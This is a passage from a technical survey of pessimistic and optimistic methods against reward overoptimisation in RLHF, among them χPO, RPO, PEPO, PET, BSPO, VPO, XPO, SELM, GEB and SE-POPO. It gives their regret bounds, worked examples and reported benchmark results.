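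### A penalty that grows as fast as the error

Huang and colleagues' remedy is based on the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which uses the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. Let C(π) be the average of π/π_ref over responses from the policy π. C(π) equals 1 when π and π_ref match, and its square root is the averaged coverage measure from the first section.

C(π) shows how far a predictor's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Let ε be the root mean square error of the predictor on responses from the reference policy. The average error on the new policy's responses is the reference policy's average of (π/π_ref) × |error|, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality this is at most

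ε × √C(π).

If a policy always gives the same response, and the reference policy gives that response with probability p, then C(π) is 1/p. With n labels, ε shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so the bound is proportional to 1/√(np), as σ is. The χ² penalty therefore measures uncertainty correctly when the labels come from the reference policy, without an ensemble or any other estimate of σ.

The penalty subtracted from the reward is β × C(π). It does not have the same shape as ε√C(π), but for any value of C,

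ε√C ≤ βC + ε²/(4β).

After the penalty, the predictor can thus overrate a policy by at most ε²/(4β), however far that policy is from the reference. Leaving out constants, the loss against any comparison policy π is at most

ε√C(π) + βC(π) + ε²/β.

The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. The best β is ε/√C(π), which reduces the bound to ε√C(π). Nobody knows C(π) for the best policy, so a developer might set β in proportion to ε instead, which gives the weaker bound ε × C(π). Huang and colleagues do not know how to find the best β from data.

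They build the penalty into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward predictor. DPO starts from the formula for the best KL-regularised policy and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The policy therefore also serves as a reward predictor.

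χ² preference optimisation, or χPO, changes one part of this formula. With z for the ratio π/π_ref, it replaces log z with z + log z. The added z comes from the χ² penalty, and the logarithm keeps every probability above zero. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy under a KL penalty can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about exp(1/β), which is 485 million at β = 0.05. Under both penalties the limit is about 1 + 1/β, or 21, up to a constant.

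The next table gives the loss against the safe response in the one-prompt example, with n = 1,000 and the wrong reward function.

| β | KL penalty alone | χ² and KL penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.003 |
| 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

At β = 0.15, the combined penalty does worse than the KL penalty alone because it leaves too much probability on the poor response. Its advantage is that it allows a much smaller β.

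Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using a model with 1 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summaries to baseline summaries.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
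| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

Unlike χPO, DPO collapses when β is small. But χPO adds a second penalty to the KL penalty, so it is more cautious at any given β. At their best settings the two are practically tied, at 56.5% and 55.8%. In this experiment, χPO made the choice of β and training time matter less but did not clearly produce a better model.

### A supervised loss that acts as an adversary

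Developers sometimes add a supervised loss to DPO, which trains the model to imitate the preferred responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show that this simple addition can be a form of pessimism. Let r(π) again be the average of r when policy π gives the responses, and let L(r) be the average of −log P over the recorded choices. They give each policy the score

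min over r of { η × [r(π) − r(π_base) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r) }

and choose the policy with the highest score. The baseline policy π_base is typically the distribution of preferred responses in the data. An adversary chooses the reward function that makes the new policy look worst relative to this baseline, but pays through L(r) if that function explains the labels badly. A smaller weight η makes it more expensive to depart from the labels.

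Searching over policies and reward functions together would be difficult for a language model. Three steps turn the problem into ordinary training:

1. Reverse the order, so that the adversary chooses r first and the policy then responds to it.
2. Use the formula for the best policy given r. The policy's reward minus its KL penalty is then β log Z.
3. Write r in terms of this policy, as DPO does. In −r(π_base), this produces −β log Z, which cancels the term from the second step.

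What remains, apart from a constant, is

ηβ × (average of −log π on the baseline's responses) + the DPO loss.

The first term is the supervised loss. Liu and colleagues call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO). The objective of Cen and colleagues has a similar derivation, and one sign makes it optimistic or pessimistic.

Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only label prefers the first to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the second response has zero probability, however the policy divides the rest between the first and the third, so the policy might give the worst response half the time. The extra term, a supervised loss on the preferred response, moves all the probability to the first. Raising β in DPO would not do this, because β changes the size of each training step on a comparison but not its direction.

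The guarantee is similar to those for other pessimistic methods, in that the loss against any policy the data cover well shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But the reversal in the first step is valid only under a condition on the reward functions, which is met if any average of two candidate functions is also a candidate. This is not true of neural networks in general.

Huang and colleagues' example with X and Y shows how letting the adversary move first can go wrong. If the policy moves first, it chooses the safe response, which is worth 0.5 under both functions, over Y, which is worth 0 under one of them. If the adversary moves first, it must pick a single function, and both serve it equally well. The policy then responds to that function alone and may choose Y. Allowing the adversary to pick the average of the two functions would solve the problem, because X and Y would each be worth only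 0.5. Huang and colleagues prove that, in their two-prompt version, DPO with a supervised loss cannot improve on the 1/log n rate for any β and η.

In practice, RPO gives small but consistent improvements. Liu and colleagues used it to train two models with about 7 billion parameters and compared each with a DPO-trained version on 150 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. RPO won 56% and 54% of the comparisons, but with so few prompts either result could be due to chance. RPO also scored higher on two standard chat benchmarks, for example 7.38 against 7.28 out of 10 for one model and 7.92 against 7.69 for the other. DPO steadily lowered the probability of the preferred responses during training, and RPO lowered it much less.

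### Pessimism when the labels come from other models

The guarantee for χPO assumes that the labelled responses come from the reference policy, and the guarantee for RPO requires a known baseline policy that the data cover well. Barla and colleagues avoid both assumptions with Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO). They split the comparisons into separate subsets and train one policy on each, using a slightly more cautious version of DPO and low-rank adaptation to save memory. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability any of these policies gives it, after a correction that puts them on the same scale.

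Suppose one member gives three responses probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another gives them 50%, 5% and 45%. Without the correction, the lowest values are 50%, 5% and 20%, which add up to 75%. Dividing by this total gives 67%, 7% and 27%. A program cannot compute this total for whole responses, but it can sample without it by drawing a response from one member and accepting it with a probability equal to the lowest value divided by that member's value. In this example, it would accept 75% of the draws. It needs more attempts when the members disagree more.

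In DPO a policy's probabilities determine its rewards, so taking the lowest probability in the ensemble also takes the lowest reward. This worst-case rule corresponds to a robustness coefficient of zero, while the KL coefficient β stays positive. PEPO therefore shows why the two coefficients in Hahami and colleagues' formula should be separate.

The proof covers only the tabular case, in which the policy learns about each prompt-response pair separately. It also requires an impractically large ensemble. For ten prompts, ten possible responses and a 5% chance of failure, it needs 35 members. In the experiments, two or three were enough, and adding more made the results worse for the 7-billion-parameter models because each member had less data.

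Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and measured how often each method's responses beat the initial model's. To save time, they applied the minimum to each token (a word or part of a word) instead of to whole responses.

| Initial model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

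These results use the best number of passes for each method. DPO's win rate rose and then fell sharply, while PEPO's levelled off. In a small artificial problem, PEPO's advantage over the other two pessimistic methods shrank when the labelled responses came from the reference policy. This supports the view that the source of the labels matters, although an ensemble of two or three models might also help for other reasons. PEPO's main practical drawback is that it does not produce a single model, so every member of the ensemble has to run whenever the policy writes an answer, and further training cannot easily start from the result.

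### Removing the KL penalty

If a reward predictor were pessimistic enough, a policy could maximise its predictions without any KL penalty. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tested this with a method called PET. Like Liu and colleagues, they use an adversary, but they change the reward predictor and leave out the KL term. The training has three stages:

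1. Fit an ordinary reward predictor to the comparisons.
2. Fine-tune it to lower the scores of the responses it currently likes best. In each step, the initial policy writes 64 responses to each prompt and the predictor selects its favourite. Training then reduces the favourite's score relative to a reference response while still requiring the predictor to explain the comparisons.
3. Train a policy on the new predictor with PPO and no KL penalty.

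Xu and colleagues used 1-billion-parameter models and the Reddit summaries. The table shows how often a larger language model preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

| Reward predictor | With KL penalty | KL divergence | Without KL penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

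Without a KL penalty, the policy collapsed with the ordinary predictor but not with PET. The result also shows that a policy can be very far from the reference policy and still write good summaries. But on this task, PET without the penalty only tied the ordinary predictor with it, at 40.8% against 40.2%. PET did better on a second task, writing positive film reviews, where it scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO.

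The proof behind PET applies only to policies that select the best of n responses, not to PPO. With n = 64, such a policy has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the policy that writes the responses. The fine-tuning therefore lowers scores on text fairly close to what the initial policy writes. Nothing guarantees that the predictor is still pessimistic at a divergence of 114, and larger models or longer training could lead PPO to errors that the fine-tuning did not correct.

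### Staying close to the labelled data instead of the reference policy

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps a restriction on the policy but bases it on the reward predictor's training data. The reward model has a second output that predicts the next token of the responses in those data. A token is unsupported if this output gives it a probability of zero. A network's probabilities are never exactly zero, so in practice the method needs a threshold.

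Dai and colleagues' method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), changes the value function, which estimates the reward that will follow from each point in a response. It assigns the lowest possible value to any continuation that begins with an unsupported token and does not directly penalise the others. They prove that, in the idealised case, the policy keeps improving until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. By contrast, a KL or uncertainty penalty also changes the ranking of responses that the predictor can judge well. For instance, with the variance penalty at β = 0.1, B loses 0.20 and falls behind A.

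Dai and colleagues tested whether unsupported tokens are a useful warning sign by pairing responses that policies wrote during training with responses from the initial model. The reward model agreed with the gold reward on 75.9% of the pairs without unsupported tokens, about as often as on ordinary test data, but on only 58.1% of the pairs with them, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

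The main experiments used a gold model with 8 billion parameters, reward models with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion, and a policy with 7 billion. Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with plain PPO, a KL penalty, a cap on predicted reward, and two pessimistic rules for an ensemble of four reward models. The gold reward kept rising under BSPO with all three reward models and reached the highest level, while most of the alternatives overoptimised. In plain PPO, the number of unsupported tokens rose steeply as overoptimisation began.

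They also tried several strengths of the KL penalty. BSPO kept improving at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had already started to get worse. This is good evidence that distance from the labelled data matters more than distance from the reference policy.

BSPO measures whether the data contain similar text, which is not the same as σ. One labelled example may be enough to make a token supported, even if the predictor has learned little from it. Supported predictions can also be wrong. The reward model misjudged roughly a quarter of the pairs without unsupported tokens, and BSPO applies no penalty to the responses in those pairs. The results also depend on a gold model whose judgements are more consistent than people's.

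## Optimism: raising uncertain rewards to find better behaviour

Pessimistic methods keep a policy close to behaviour that people have labelled, so they never test whether behaviour further from those examples would be better. Optimistic methods can test this if people keep labelling what the policy does, because people then judge each new behaviour it tries.

### Good, or soon known to be bad

The optimistic rule's loss is at most twice the width on the behaviour it selects, but this limit is of little use when the set of labels is final. With repeated labelling, people label the selected behaviour next, so a large width does not last. If the option with the highest upper bound is good, choosing it loses little, and if it is bad, its label lowers the bound and the rule selects another option.

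This example uses responses A, B and C from the first section, with k = 1 and labels that are scores with a noise standard deviation of 0.3. C has the highest upper bound, 1.00, so the policy tries it. If C's true reward is 0.20 and the label matches it exactly, C's mean falls from 0.55 to 0.31 and its σ from 0.45 to 0.25. Its upper bound is then 0.56, below those of A and B, so the policy switches permanently to B. If C's true reward is 0.95 and the label again matches it, the mean rises to 0.83 and the upper bound to 1.08, so the policy keeps choosing C.

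The table gives the total regret over 20 rounds, assuming that every label matches the true reward and that A and B are worth their means.

| True reward of C | Labels | Pessimism | Greedy | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | every round | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | every round | 7.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | none | 2.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.95 | none | 7.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

Labels make no difference here to the pessimistic and greedy policies, which keep choosing A and B respectively and so never learn anything about C. For the optimistic policy, labels reduce the loss caused by a wrong guess from 10.0 to 0.5.

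The same reasoning gives a bound on the regret over T rounds with m options. Every option starts with one label, and the noise has standard deviation s. An option with n labels has a width of ks/√n, so choosing it adds at most 2ks/√n to the regret. The total over all rounds is at most 4ks√(mT), or 4ks√(m/T) per round. With 10 options, s = 0.3 and k = 2, the average regret is at most 0.076 after 10,000 rounds and 0.0076 after a million.

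Without labels, optimism amplifies the predictor's errors. In the earlier example with 100 responses, choosing by μ + 3σ picks one of the worse responses almost every time, and if nobody labels the choice, the policy never stops choosing such responses.

Labelling a response may not help if the label is wrong. In most of the language model experiments below, a reward model provides the labels. A policy that explores unusual responses may produce some that this model overrates, and more labels from the same model will not correct the mistake.

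In 2022, Liang and colleagues' RUNE brought a simple form of the upper bound to simulated robots that learn from human comparisons. It trains the policy on an ensemble's mean reward plus a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation, and lowers the multiple during training. Using this method for language models would require several reward models, and the newer methods avoid computing the standard deviation at all.

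### Why random sampling is not enough

A language model already tries different responses by chance, because the KL penalty keeps its policy random. Relying on this randomness is called passive exploration. It works badly when the best response is rare under the reference policy, and a small β makes the problem much worse.

Suppose one response has nearly all the reference probability, and another has a small probability p but a reward that is higher by Δ. The best KL-regularised policy gives the rare response more than half of the probability whenever p exceeds exp(−Δ/β). For Δ = 0.5 and β = 0.05, that threshold is about 1 in 22,000, so the ideal policy may put about half its probability on a response that the reference policy produces once in 22,000 attempts. At β = 0.02, the threshold is about 1 in 72 billion.

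*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for online DPO, which repeats DPO after every new comparison between two responses from the current policy. For any β below about 0.087, the paper constructs a problem with only two possible responses where, with at least some fixed probability, every policy online DPO produces loses at least 1/8 until the number of rounds exceeds ½exp(1/(8β)). That threshold is about 260 comparisons at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. Greedy methods can still achieve logarithmic regret under a KL penalty, as the next section explains.

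### A bonus that needs no σ

The alternative is to build optimism into the fitting of the reward. Many reward functions explain a limited set of comparisons about equally well. An optimistic method picks one that fits the data and also promises a high reward to whoever acts on it. Let L(r) again be the sum of −log P over the recorded choices, and let J*(r) be the highest value of the KL-regularised objective that any policy can reach if r is the true reward. The method minimises

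L(r) − α × J*(r),

where a larger α means more optimism.

To see the connection with σ, leave out the KL penalty and assume that the reward is linear and that L is quadratic around its minimum θ̂, with curvature matrix H. For a response with features z, the best compromise between fit and promise is θ̂ + αH⁻¹z. This raises the predicted reward by ασ², where σ² = zᵀH⁻¹z, and worsens the fit by α²σ²/2. Choosing the reward function and the response together therefore selects the response with the highest

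μ + (α/2)σ².

The method thus adds a variance bonus with λ = α/2 without ever calculating a variance. With the numbers for A, B and C, it picks C when α is above about 1.85 and B otherwise.

*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the same intuition for language models. Trying the response with the highest fitted reward loses nothing if that response really is the best, and if its reward is high only because nobody has labelled anything similar, feedback on it removes the error.

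Because comparisons leave the absolute level of rewards free, adding a constant to every reward could raise J* without limit. Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), the method of Cen and colleagues, prevents this with the zero-average convention from the first section, applied to a fixed calibration distribution π_cal. The convention also makes J* easy to calculate. If π is the best policy for r, DPO's formula for the reward implies, for every response,

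β log Z(x) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).

The left side, averaged over prompts, is J*(r). Averaging the right side over π_cal removes the reward, which leaves

J*(r) = −β × average of log(π/π_ref) under π_cal.

Everything is now in terms of the policy, as in DPO, and training minimises

DPO loss + sign × αβ × average of log π under π_cal.

A sign of +1 makes the method optimistic, because training moves probability from the calibration responses to other responses. The method is pessimistic with a sign of −1, which trains the model to imitate the calibration responses. If the calibration responses are the preferred responses in the data, the added term is then the supervised loss of RPO from the previous section.

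Two other methods published in the same month use nearly the same extra term. Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), from Xie and colleagues, adds α times the log-probability that the policy gives to responses from the reference policy. Self-exploring language models (SELM), from Zhang and colleagues, measures rewards relative to the reference policy's average, which produces the same term.

VPO, XPO and SELM differ in which responses people compare. VPO draws both responses from the current policy, while XPO draws one from the current policy and one from the reference policy. SELM ranks a new response together with the two already in the dataset, trains on the best and worst of the three, and makes the resulting model the reference for the next round.

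### Guarantees and early results

For linear rewards, Cen and colleagues prove that VPO's total regret grows in proportion to √T, the usual rate for optimistic methods. The bound also contains the factor exp(C/β), where C limits the size of the reward's parameters. At C = 1 and β = 0.05 that factor is 485 million, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for the values of β that developers use.

XPO's guarantee has no such factor. Apart from logarithms and a factor for the range of implicit rewards, its loss after T rounds is of order

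e^(2R) × √(C_cov/T),

where R is the range of the true rewards. The coverability C_cov is the largest ratio between any policy's probabilities and those of the best possible data distribution, not the reference policy's. With two responses it is at most 2, however rarely the reference policy gives one of them. This is the improvement over passive exploration, whose bounds depend on what the reference policy happens to cover. The factor e^(2R) remains, and it is 7 for R = 1 but 22,000 for R = 5. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. The bonus makes the loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as β approaches zero.

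SELM and VPO both improved a 7-billion-parameter model over three rounds, using a small reward model as the labeller. The table shows how often, after adjusting for length, a judge preferred the model's answers to those of a strong baseline. Iterative DPO is online DPO with large batches and no bonus.

| Round | Iterative DPO | VPO | SELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 22.5% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
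| 3 | 22.2% | 22.2% | 24.3% |

After three rounds, SELM beat the method without a bonus by two percentage points, and VPO tied with it. With a stronger 8-billion-parameter model, SELM reached 34.7%, against 33.2% for iterative DPO. These gains are small, but the bonus adds almost no computation.

Exploration also has drawbacks. In a simulation with ten responses, VPO had slightly higher regret than the greedy rule for about 100 rounds but lower regret in the long run. When Cen and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, VPO's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's but ended higher. Zhang and colleagues found that a weak bonus (α = 0.0001) made SELM behave like iterative DPO, while a strong one made it overly optimistic and less effective. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched methods with passive or heuristic exploration using significantly less preference data.

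### Does the bonus vanish under a KL penalty?

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the theory behind these bonuses is wrong. They give a lemma that, for the objective L(r) − αJ*(r) with a KL penalty, training with the bonus leads to the same set of policies as training without it.

For a single prompt, J*(r) equals β log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. DPO's expression for the reward is β log(π/π_ref), so exp(r/β) equals π/π_ref, which averages to 1 under the reference policy for every policy π. Z is therefore 1 and J*(r) is 0, so the bonus is always zero.

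The bonus disappears when the lemma replaces r with β log(π/π_ref). The full formula for the reward also contains β log Z, and omitting this term fixes the free constant by the convention Z = 1. Since β log Z is the bonus itself, this convention sets the bonus to zero.

VPO fixes the constant differently, so the lemma does not cover it. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C probability 1/3 each, β is 0.1, and the labels show that B's reward is 0.1 higher than A's but give no information about C's. The next table compares the bonus J* under the two conventions for three guesses about C's reward that fit the labels equally well. In each row, the rewards average zero under the reference policy before the lemma's convention shifts them.

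| Reward of C | J*, average reward zero | J*, Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

With VPO's convention, the bonus favours the guess that C is excellent, as an optimistic method should. SELM avoids the lemma in the same way, by subtracting the reference policy's average reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the added terms in all three methods work in practice, which they attribute to "adaptations and approximations".

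They also object that VPO's implementation calibrates on rejected responses, whose average reward need not be zero. This objection is weak because the reward's additive constant can be chosen to give any fixed distribution an average of zero. The more serious problem is that the rejected responses change from round to round, while the proof requires a fixed calibration distribution.

Their other result concerns penalties that replace the KL divergence with a different measure of distance. Here the uncorrected bonus does harm, because it is largest when the policy equals the reference policy and so rewards the policy for what the reference policy already does. With the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's responses, the bonus is β times the reference policy's average of log(π/π_ref). If the reference policy gives two responses probabilities of 90% and 10%, a policy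 that gives each 50% has a bonus of −0.37β, while the reference policy has a bonus of 0.

This result also depends on the free constant. If the average reward under the reference policy is zero, J* can never be negative, because the reference policy is one of the candidates in the maximum that defines J*, and its reward and penalty are both zero. In the example, the bonus for the 50–50 policy becomes +0.27β, and the bonus for the reference policy stays at 0. Li and colleagues contend that the earlier methods' adaptations do not extend beyond the KL divergence. That may be true of the practical formulas, but the same choice of constant also works for other divergences.

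### The repair and its results

The paper's own method, the general exploratory bonus (GEB), is based on the condition that a bonus should push a response's probability up more strongly the less often past policies gave that response. In practice, GEB uses the reference policy's probability for this purpose. To cancel the pull towards the reference policy, it replaces the reward inside the bonus with one that also depends on that policy.

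With a KL penalty, the bonus is, apart from constants, the average over the reference policy's responses of a function u that falls as the policy's probability π rises. Li and colleagues test three such functions, including 1/π. Choosing u = 1 − log π gives the term in SELM and XPO, so these methods also meet the condition. Like the KL penalty, GEB uses probability as a substitute for label counts, so the bonus still encourages a rare response even if people have already labelled it many times.

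The main experiments ran for three rounds and used a reward model as the labeller. The table shows how often the trained policy beat its initial model under a KL penalty. The last row gives the range over the three functions.

| Method | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
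| GEB | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

In five repeated runs, GEB beat DPO on Mistral by two to three percentage points. On Llama the average gain was between 1.0 and 1.7 points, and for one of the functions the gain could easily be due to chance. The repeated runs did not include SELM, XPO or VPO. The best of these three scored about one point below the best version of GEB, which is roughly the variation between runs, so the comparison does not establish that GEB is better than the methods the GEB paper criticises.

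Li and colleagues also trained with the uncorrected bonus. The resulting models scored exactly the same as DPO under a KL penalty, as their lemma predicts, but worse than DPO in three of four cases with two other divergences.

GEB had a clearer advantage in an experiment designed to make good responses rare. The researchers took 17,000 mathematics problems, removed about 5,000 that the initial model could solve within two attempts, and trained on the rest. They then checked whether at least one of 16 answers to each test problem was correct.

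| Test set | DPO | GEB with u = 1/π |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 29.5% |

A program verified the answers, so the labels had almost no errors, and such labels suit optimism. The AIME has only 30 problems, but the gain on the larger OlympiadBench is substantial. In a simulation with 1,000 options, where the best was initially rare, all three versions of GEB found it, while the DPO policy settled on a worse option.

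### When the comparison shrinks the wrong interval

The argument for optimism assumes that a label shrinks the uncertainty interval of the chosen option. A score does this, but a comparison only reduces uncertainty about the difference in reward between two responses, which may not be the difference that made the policy optimistic. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that VPO and XPO's sampling rule can both fail for this reason.

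The example for VPO has one good response with a reward of 1 and two poor ones with a reward of 0. The reference policy assigns each response a probability of 1/3, and the calibration distribution assigns the good one more than 1/2. VPO begins by drawing two responses. With probability 4/9 both are poor, in which case the label is for a comparison between poor responses.

It is still unknown how the poor responses compare with the good one, so the optimistic fit gives at least one poor response a far higher reward. The next policy then almost never produces the good response. People again compare the poor responses with each other, which does not reduce the uncertainty about how they compare with the good one. If the predictor's maximum reward is 10β, each draw has a less than 0.005% chance of being the good response. Whatever the value of α, the policy has at least a 16% chance of losing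 at least 0.5 in every round for 11,000 rounds.

One remedy is to compare each new response with one from the calibration distribution, as XPO does with the reference policy, but this fails if the reference policy is poor. In the second example by Li and Yan, the reference policy nearly always gives a response with a reward of 0, and two rare responses have rewards of 10 and 8. Against the common response, the one with reward 8 loses about once in 3,000 comparisons and the one with reward 10 about once in 22,000, so it takes thousands of labels to tell them apart. A few dozen labels would be enough if people compared the two directly, because they would pick the better one 88% of the time.

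This lower bound is much weaker than the one for VPO. It guarantees a loss of only 0.01 per round, with a probability of at least 1/64. It also assumes a fixed reference policy, whereas SELM as implemented replaces the reference after each round.

Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the policy of the round before, and calibrating the reward on the latest policy instead of a fixed distribution. The current policy favours responses whose advantage over the previous policy is uncertain, and the comparison measures this advantage. They prove that the total regret grows roughly in proportion to

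T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

and that the other quantities in the problem enter only as polynomials, not exponentials. The exponent is 0.50 when β is 0, 0.52 when β is 0.1 and 0.67 when β is 1. They conjecture that a rate slower than √T is the unavoidable price of removing the exponential factors.

The proof covers only a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and the bound grows with at least the square of their number. A language model can write far too many responses for the bound to be useful in practice. The reason for the improvement may still carry over, because it depends on which two responses people compare rather than on how many responses are possible. A later section covers methods that choose comparisons directly by the information they would give.

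### Replacing the opponent as the policy improves

The factor e^(2R) in XPO's guarantee comes from the flatness of the Bradley-Terry curve at large reward gaps, as in the second example. At a gap of 10, the curve's slope is about 0.00005, so by linear approximation an error of 0.001 in the estimated win probability can correspond to a reward error of 20. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the exponential factor with a method called SE-POPO. Removing it matters most for questions with a single correct answer, where one response beats another almost every time.

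SE-POPO makes two changes. Its bonus promises a high probability of beating an opponent instead of a high reward, and the opponent, which is the policy that writes the other response in each comparison, changes over time:

1. Use the reference policy as the opponent.
2. Collect comparisons against this opponent and train optimistically until the policy beats it nearly as often as the best policy would.
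3. Make the trained policy the new opponent and repeat.

Comparisons with a weak opponent cannot distinguish two strong responses, but learning to beat it reliably is still progress. Suppose the opponent's reward is 10 below the best policy's, and each round of training brings the new policy's win probability to within 0.1 of the best policy's. The best policy wins almost every time, so the new policy wins about 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward 2.2 above the opponent's. If each new policy becomes the next opponent, the distance from the best policy falls to 7.8, 5.6, 3.5, 1.6 and finally 0.6. Comparisons are then informative again, because neither side wins nearly every time.

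Chen and colleagues prove that about R repetitions are enough. The number of labels needed for a loss of at most ε then grows in proportion to R⁷/ε², whereas XPO's bound implies growth of at least e^(4R)/ε². At R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million and e^(4R) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The main proof assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features and that β is very small. Even R⁷ is far too large to predict how many labels a real system needs.

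The version that they tested is simpler than the one in the main theorem. Estimating the full bonus requires new responses from the policy at every training step, which was too slow, so they kept only the part that lowers the probability of the opponent's responses. They prove that this costs little when β is small. Training an 8-billion-parameter model for three rounds, again with a reward model as the labeller, gave these results:

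| Method | Wins against the initial model | Wins on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 36.1% | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 38.2% | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 40.1% | 2,358 |

The three methods score almost equally in the first column, which uses the labeller that also guided training. They differ more on AlpacaEval, a public benchmark with a separate judge. Both bonuses made the answers slightly longer. Chen and colleagues explain that a long response has a low probability, so a term that lowers log-probabilities encourages length. The bonus therefore favours some responses for a reason unrelated to missing labels, and a labeller that prefers long answers would strengthen this effect.

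They also tested the choice of opponent on its own, using iterative DPO without a bonus. After three rounds, a policy trained on comparisons between its own responses beat the initial model 91.2% of the time. A policy trained on comparisons between its responses and the initial model's did so 89.4% of the time. The second policy's rewards barely rose between the second and third rounds. By then it won nearly every comparison, so new labels added little information.

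## Whether the KL penalty makes both corrections unnecessary

Pessimism and optimism both change the reward estimate. A third position is that the KL penalty makes the unchanged estimate good enough. The penalty keeps the policy random, so the policy continues to produce every kind of response that the reference policy produces, and people continue to label them. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves a version of this claim for training with new labels and for training on a fixed dataset, but its guarantees are useful only when the penalty is strong.

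### How far a KL-regularised policy can move

Suppose every reward, true or estimated, lies between 0 and 1. The best KL-regularised policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z. The numerator is between 1 and exp(1/β), and so is Z, because Z is an average of such numerators. The policy's probability for any response is therefore between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times the reference probability, whichever reward function is learned from the labels.

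Without a KL penalty there is no such limit. After a few unlucky labels, a greedy policy can stop giving a good response entirely, and then nobody labels that response again.

### The proof for greedy learning

In each round, the online version of the algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. People compare the two, and the algorithm fits the reward to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood. The next policy is the best KL-regularised policy for that reward.

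Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, give a short proof for the simpler case in which people score a single response per round. It has three steps:

1. The loss on the KL-regularised objective J is at most 1/β times an average squared reward error. The average is over an intermediate policy, which is the best policy for some mixture of the estimated and true rewards.
2. The probabilities that any two KL-regularised policies give a response differ by a factor of at most exp(2/β). The squared error under the intermediate policy is therefore at most exp(2/β) times the squared error under the policies that collected the labels. After t labels, that error is of order 1/t.
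3. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is about log T, so the total regret grows roughly logarithmically.

The squared error in the first step makes the fast rate possible. Because the best policy maximises J, small departures from it reduce J very little. Suppose two responses have equal rewards and equal reference probabilities, and β is 0.1. Overestimating the reward of one of them by 0.1 lowers J by 0.011, and overestimating it by 0.05 lowers J by 0.003. Without the penalty, the loss can be as large as the error, which is of order 1/√t. Over 10,000 rounds, the 1/t terms add up to about 10 and the 1/√t terms to about 200.

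With N candidate reward functions and a failure probability of δ, the regret is at most of order

(1/β) × exp(2/β) × log T × log(NT/δ).

The original bound in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* has the eluder dimension in place of log T. The eluder dimension roughly measures how often a learner that has fitted all earlier responses can still mispredict a new one, and it can be large for flexible models. Wang and colleagues remove the eluder dimension for comparisons as well as for scores.

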